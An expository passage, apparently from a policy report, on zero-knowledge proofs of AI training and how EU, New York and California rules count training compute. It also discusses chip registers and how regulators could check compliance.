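A trusted setup, such as the one Groth16 needs, uses secret random numbers that participants must destroy afterwards, because anyone who knew all of them could prove false statements. Organisers therefore usually ask many people to contribute in turn, and the setup is safe if at least one of them destroys their part.

Setups can also fail by accident. In 2018, a cryptographer working on the cryptocurrency Zcash discovered that its published setup data included values that would have let anyone create counterfeit coins. The developers fixed the problem and found no evidence of counterfeiting, but it was hard to be certain because the proofs hid the amounts people paid.

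The STARK proofs in Peigné and colleagues' design rely on hash functions and need no trusted setup, but they still need correct constraints. In the fixed-point example earlier, the prover showed that 21 × 36 = 16 × 47 + 4, and a separate check kept the remainder between 0 and 15. If a programmer forgot that check, the prover could claim any quotient, such as 1,000 with a remainder of −15,244. A developer that noticed the omission could steer its weights to any values it wanted and still produce valid proofs.

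Such mistakes are common. In a 2024 survey, Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues studied 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems and found that most of the constraint errors were missing constraints. Ordinary testing rarely reveals a missing constraint, because honest proofs still pass. Programmers notice an excessive constraint much sooner, because it makes honest proofs fail.

Several teams have written independent programs to check the ballot proof's few equations. A training proof needs far more constraints. Peigné and colleagues would build them all into one public system, which many people could inspect. A second checking program would add little protection if it used the same faulty constraints.

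### How long soundness and secrecy have to last

Soundness has to hold when somebody checks a proof and relies on the result. If an auditor accepts a proof in 2027 and someone breaks the proof system in 2035, the auditor's decision remains justified. But a person who first sees the proof in 2035 needs evidence that it existed before the break.

An attacker can store a published record and try to break it later, so its secrets must stay hidden for as long as they matter. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting data to unlock later. A vote may need to stay secret for the voter's lifetime. Most model weights lose their commercial value much sooner, though personal information in the training data may remain sensitive.

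Training proofs have an advantage over encrypted ballots. Each published ciphertext contains a whole vote, so anyone who found a quick way to recover exponents could read every ElGamal ballot ever published. A developer doesn't have to publish its weights in any form. It can publish a 32-byte Merkle root, which is far too short to contain 810 gigabytes of weights, so no mathematical discovery could recover them from the root alone. Cryptographers can also design the proofs so that their secrecy doesn't depend on any problem being hard to solve.

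These distinctions became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

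Three days earlier, the NSA (2026) had advised operators of national security systems to speed up the same move immediately. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use. The agency's chief technology officer wouldn't name the algorithms either.

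These announcements don't show whether the discovery affects ballots or training proofs. The new standards replace methods that rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or recovering exponents. ElGamal and Groth16 depend on the second problem, so concern about them is reasonable. If recovering exponents became easy, attackers could read old ballots and forge new Groth16 proofs.

Proofs based only on hashes look safer for now. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature scheme built from the common hash functions SHA-2 and SHA-3, and the companies say the standards are unaffected. Their statement doesn't cover Poseidon, the newer hash function that Peigné and colleagues use inside their proofs, because it isn't in those standards.

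Newer cryptography can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using a Claude model significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

These discoveries also change who the auditor has to worry about. An ordinary voter is very unlikely to know of a mathematical weakness that election officials have never heard of. For training proofs, the provers would be the companies that train the largest models, and two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, have just found weaknesses that outsiders can't identify. Both companies promptly reported theirs to the US government, and Britain learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels.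 An auditor without such channels can't check whether its own proof system is affected. A dishonest developer could keep a discovery secret and use it to forge proofs.

Auditors could require developers to keep the data and enough records to prove a training run again under a different proof system. This is possible in principle, but the developer would have to pay for the proving computation a second time. In ElectionGuard, the voter's device couldn't make a new proof, because it erases its randomness after the voter casts the ballot.

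### What a valid proof still discloses

Zero knowledge hides the witness, but the statement is public, and so are the circumstances in which the developer makes the proof. Some designs reveal the full architecture. Peigné and colleagues keep it private, and they argue that outsiders could infer only the number of layers and the approximate scale, which they say developers already disclose under existing rules.

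Their design appears to disclose more than that. The record has one link for each step, so its length reveals the number of steps. If the developer publishes the links as it trains, their timing shows how long each step takes and when the run stops after a crash. The compute counter is also public, so anyone can calculate the FLOP per step from two readings.

For a Llama-sized run, the counter rises by about 3.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per step. If a new link appeared every six seconds and each GPU achieved 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a competitor could work out that the developer was using about 16,000 GPUs. A competitor that correctly guessed the batch size of 16 million tokens could divide the FLOP per step by six times that number to get the model's parameter count, about 405 billion. The developer could prevent this by keeping the counter in a commitment and proving only that it was below the limit.

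An auditor could still learn the total by asking for several proofs with different limits. Suppose the developer has committed to a total of 38, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the auditor knows only that it is between 0 and 127. The auditor could find the exact number with seven proofs by asking whether the total is at most 63, then 31, then 47, and so on. Each proof would be perfectly zero-knowledge, revealing only whether the total was within that limit. The rules should therefore fix the limit in advance and let the developer refuse to prove anything about other limits.

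## Computation and data that lie outside the declared run

A proof of training covers one declared run. Even if the developer makes the proof honestly, the model can still exceed the limit, because the law may count work done outside the run, such as using another model to write the training data. The developer could also train a second model without declaring it.

### What counts as training compute

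The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give the most detailed rules for counting compute. Their general principle is that developers should include all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". They also specify what to count in common cases.

| Work | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other updates to the weights | Yes |
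| Generating synthetic data that stay private, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or starts from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that are publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Experiments that help only through lessons learnt by humans | No |
| Training the larger model whose outputs teach a smaller one (*distillation*) | No |
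| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Recomputing intermediate values to save memory | No |

Under the third row, a developer that starts a declared run from secretly trained weights, as in the earlier example, has underreported the total.

Developers can estimate the total from GPU use or from the model's architecture, with an allowed error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer whose true total was 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore report 10²⁵ in good faith and avoid the presumption of systemic risk.

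Floating-point operations count equally at every precision. The AI Act's threshold refers only to these operations, so on a literal reading it would exclude most of the work in an all-integer training run, the kind of run that is easiest to prove. That work would count in California and New York, where the laws cover both integer and floating-point operations.

The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* aren't legally binding, but they will guide enforcement. The Commission has warned that their list of exclusions may change. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments, lists no new rule for counting compute. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested technical standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that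 month.

American state law is much less detailed. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 and adopted California's definition almost word for word, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The compute total includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The definition doesn't mention synthetic data, merged weights, failed experiments or estimation error.

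The European rule for modified models is harder still to turn into a relation, because the limit depends partly on what a company can be expected to know, which a proof about committed numbers can't establish. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an original trained with 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that is 1.3 × 10²⁵. But if the company can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit for a model with systemic risk is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A modification of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is therefore below the limit if the company knows the original figure and above it if the second limit applies.

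A developer above the European threshold must also give the Commission its estimated total, to two significant figures, so it would gain little from a proof that hides this number. Such a proof would mainly help developers that claim to be below the threshold, and the choice of counting rule can determine whether that claim is true.

### One model under five rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 13.3 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives

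6 × 10¹¹ × (1.33 × 10¹³) ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is below the European threshold of 10²⁵.

Llama 3.1 405B wrote two trillion of those tokens. The developer had it write four trillion and discarded the worse half. Writing text takes only forward passes, so the four trillion tokens took

2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This leaves out the work of reading the prompts.

| Rule | Total in FLOP | Compared with 10²⁵ |
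|---|---|---|
| Count only updates to the new model's weights | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| Add the synthetic text that the developer kept | 9.6 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| Add the discarded text too (the Commission's rule for private data) | 1.12 × 10²⁵ | Over |
| Apply the Commission's rule after the developer publishes the synthetic text | 8.0 × 10²⁴ | Under |
| Count all the private text and Llama's own training | 4.9 × 10²⁵ | Over |

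The weights are identical in all five rows. Under the Commission's rule, the discarded text takes the model over the threshold, and posting the synthetic text on a public website brings it back under. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. The permitted error could also bring the model under the threshold, since a good-faith estimate of 8.7 × 10²⁴ is acceptable when the true total is less than 30% above it, as it is here.

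Lawyers don't agree about the last row. The blog Technology's Legal Edge says companies should also count the compute used to create the original model when checking whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. The Commission's list excludes that compute. But the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, and names distillation as one of the techniques that make a model's boundaries hard to define. A company that distils its own large model could find support for either reading.

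New York's original RAISE Act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The March amendments removed this clause. At two dollars per GPU-hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the model in the example would cost about $11 million to train. Under the original clause, it would therefore have been a frontier model if its teacher had been above 10²⁶ FLOP, even though it used only 8% of the threshold compute.

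### When data are also computation

In the example, a developer might have improved the model by spending more on either training or better data. A proof that counts only training steps leaves out the spending on data.

Distillation can make the uncounted computation larger than the counted computation. If the developer trains the new model to match the teacher's probabilities for every next token, instead of training it on text that the teacher writes, the teacher has to process all 13.3 trillion training tokens. This takes about 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the new model's own training. The Commission's list doesn't include this case, but its general principle suggests that the teacher's computation counts, which would bring the total to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

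Reinforcement learning links data and compute even more closely, because the model has to compute the training data first. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores these attempts (*rollouts*), and the developer uses them to update the weights so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.

Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates ten trillion tokens of rollouts, and the developer trains it on the most useful tenth. Generating the rollouts takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the updates take only 6 × 10²³. If the rollouts count as private synthetic data, the total is 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than four times the compute for the updates alone. The Commission excludes the training of the model that scores the rollouts but doesn't specify whether running that model counts.

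Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that synthetic data, self-play and longer reasoning during use have weakened the link between pre-training compute and capability. These techniques rely heavily on the kind of computation a model performs when it answers a customer.

Computation that wasn't part of training when it ran can be classed as training computation later. Suppose a model writes an answer for a customer in March, which nobody regards as training, and the developer adds that answer to a private training set in September. The forward passes from March then become synthetic data generation. To include them in its compute total, the developer needs a record of work that it had no reason to count at the time. If it buys the text from another company, it may not know the size of the model that wrote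 it.

Limits on data have a similar gap. If a rule forbids training on unlicensed books, a developer could train one model on the books, have it write a trillion tokens of summaries and imitations, and train a second model on those. The second model's committed data would contain none of the books, so the model would comply unless the rule also covers data that reached it through the first model. In the Commission's view, when a company becomes the provider of a modified model, its copyright policy and public data summary only have to cover the data used for the modification, not the data inherited from the original model.

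A court can decide case by case whether some piece of work contributed to a model. The relation in a zero-knowledge proof must be defined for every possible witness before the developer makes the proof, so it can include a criterion like "contributed to the model's capabilities" only if someone has expressed that criterion as a calculation.

### Fixing the definition by convention

Election law also depends on conventions, such as a voting age of 18 and one vote per person. If a legislature allowed two votes per person, it would only have to change the permitted set in the ballot proof. A regulator could define training compute by convention too. For example, it could count 6 FLOP per weight per training token and 2 FLOP per weight per generated token, then add the recorded totals of any earlier models.

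Explicit counting rules would resolve many of the ambiguities. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes two copies with 10²⁴ FLOP each, and averages their weights. Adding the full history of both copies gives 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but counting the shared base only once gives 9 × 10²⁴. The regulator could require the second method with a one-sentence rule, and the proof could identify the shared base by its commitment. The regulator could treat a list of public data sets similarly, with a Merkle root for the list and a Merkle path to prove that each entry is on it.

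Compute is only a stand-in for what regulators care about, so a developer can obey the limit and still defeat its purpose, which a voter can't do with the ballot rule. Developers can use whatever the convention leaves out to improve a model without approaching the limit, as the example of the published synthetic text shows. They could also use the exemption for lessons learnt by humans this way if a program, instead of a person, studies the failed experiments and chooses the next settings.

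Regulators can close these gaps as they find them, but the definition keeps changing. The Commission first proposed 10²² FLOP as the indicative threshold for a general-purpose model and then adopted 10²³, as Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes. New York's distillation clause was removed about three months after the governor signed it.

A regulator could apply the definition in force when a run begins, much as election rules are frozen before each vote. This would work well for a single run, but less well under the Commission's view that a provider's later changes all belong to the same model, even after its release. A model could begin under one definition and be updated under another, and the developer might not have kept the records that the second requires.

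Some conventions also need evidence that a proof can't supply. The Commission's rule on discarded data is sensible, since the developer needed all four trillion tokens to select the best two trillion. But the training run contains no trace of the discarded tokens, so the developer could commit to the text it kept, prove how much compute went into producing it, and omit the rest. To detect this, an auditor would need to know what the machines had been doing before the run began.

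### A voter list for chips

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and ruling out undeclared uses. Erben and colleagues make a similar distinction for training runs. Proofs of training are almost entirely a way to check declared runs.

An election has a list of voters to check ballots against. The nearest equivalent for undeclared computation is a record of all AI chips and their use, and it could miss very few of them. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, about 8,000 H100s can perform 10²⁶ FLOP in a year, and 800 can perform 10²⁵. If a register covered 99% of ten million such chips, the missing 100,000 could perform more than 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

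A register would track each chip from the factory and record its owner and location. Shavit's proposal includes this kind of supply-chain monitoring, so that nobody can secretly collect a large number of chips. Inspectors can check the entries by sampling. If an owner of a million registered chips had moved 8,000 to a hidden site, inspectors who checked 574 randomly chosen chips would have a 99% chance of finding at least one missing.

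Sampling the register can't reveal a chip that was never on it. Factory records help with new chips, but an inspector would have to trace older or smuggled ones in other ways. The owner of an unregistered chip also has a reason to keep quiet, unlike eligible voters who find their names missing from a voter list and may complain.

The closest existing legal measure is a list of companies. According to Cooley, from January 2027 large frontier developers in New York must file a statement giving their names, addresses and certain owners, and the regulator must publish a list of those that have filed. The list won't cover chips, and it depends on developers to identify themselves.

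**Known data centres.** A registered chip can work on something different every hour, so inspectors also need an account of its time. The Commission's hardware-based formula for estimating compute is

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they achieve.

Suppose inspectors know that a data centre contains 16,384 H100s, and its owner declares one run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. The European Commission uses a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for the H100. If the chips averaged 40% of that peak, the declared run took 68 days, and the owner could have used the other 22 days to train another model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If they averaged 50%, the declared run took only 54 days, and the owner could have used 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for other training in the remaining time.

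Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware estimate with one based on the model's size and data. A false declaration would be harder to sustain if the two estimates had to agree. But if the auditor tolerates the Commission's 30% error, the margin on this declared run is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to hide a second model above the European threshold.

A more precise account needs evidence of what the chips were doing, from sources such as the network taps, sealed re-execution and on-chip counters discussed earlier. It also needs evidence of idle time, because an auditor can't tell from a list of declared jobs whether the chips were idle between them. A full account would have to cover research, customer requests and failed runs, most of which have nothing to do with the declared model.

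Inspectors can look for hidden data centres by checking for unusual purchases, construction or electricity use, and staff can report what they know. These methods work better for huge sites than for the smallest ones that matter. At 700 watts each, 8,000 H100s draw 5.6 megawatts before cooling and other equipment, which is a modest load for an industrial site. A developer could also split a run among several sites, using training methods that only occasionally exchange updates between them.

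Whistleblowers can help in these cases because a secret run requires people who know about it. Erben et al. and Baker et al. both include them among the possible methods. Their legal protection varies. California's law forbids frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks or violations. Cooley reports that New York removed its equivalent section in March.

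Baker and colleagues conclude that countries could eventually check compliance through six largely independent approaches, so that others remain if one fails. The approaches draw on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and methods that rely on people. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them, and Baker and colleagues warn that the whole system would need safeguards against abuse and concentration of power. An election auditor can usually start from a public list of voters, but an auditor of AI training would first have to build much of the system that produces a comparable list.

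### Total FLOP as a first filter

Even a perfect account of chips might be of little use to an auditor if it contained only totals. Cankaya objects that total FLOP is too coarse to police. A fleet of 200,000 GPUs, the size in Cankaya's inference example, could perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second each, which is 25 times the American threshold, while only answering customers' questions. A training run at the threshold would add 4% to that total, and an auditor couldn't distinguish it from a busy month of customer use.

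Limiting the fleet's total compute would restrict ordinary services long before it prevented a frontier training run. Limiting only training compute brings back the problem of deciding which computations are training. Two runs that use equal compute can also produce very different models, because better data and methods get more capability from it.

Erben and colleagues accept much of this criticism but still defend compute thresholds for a narrower purpose. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, but they can't test capabilities until a model exists. Outsiders such as cloud providers may be able to check compute use without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a threshold directs attention to the companies with the most resources. Erben and colleagues recommend using a threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer scrutiny.

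The European threshold may be too low to work as a filter, since Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed it. But regulators can tolerate errors in a filter that they couldn't tolerate in a cap, because they can correct them afterwards. A provider whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can present evidence that the model doesn't pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable.

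A filter can also use much simpler evidence than a proof of training, such as a chip count. With 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so an organisation with fewer than about 1,600 of them can't reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. This limit covers fine-tuning, rollouts, discarded data and failed experiments, so nobody has to decide which of them count. The auditor still needs to know that the organisation has no other chips, rents none and buys no synthetic data from a company that has them. The largest developers own far more than 1,600 chips, so the count can't rule out that they exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP.
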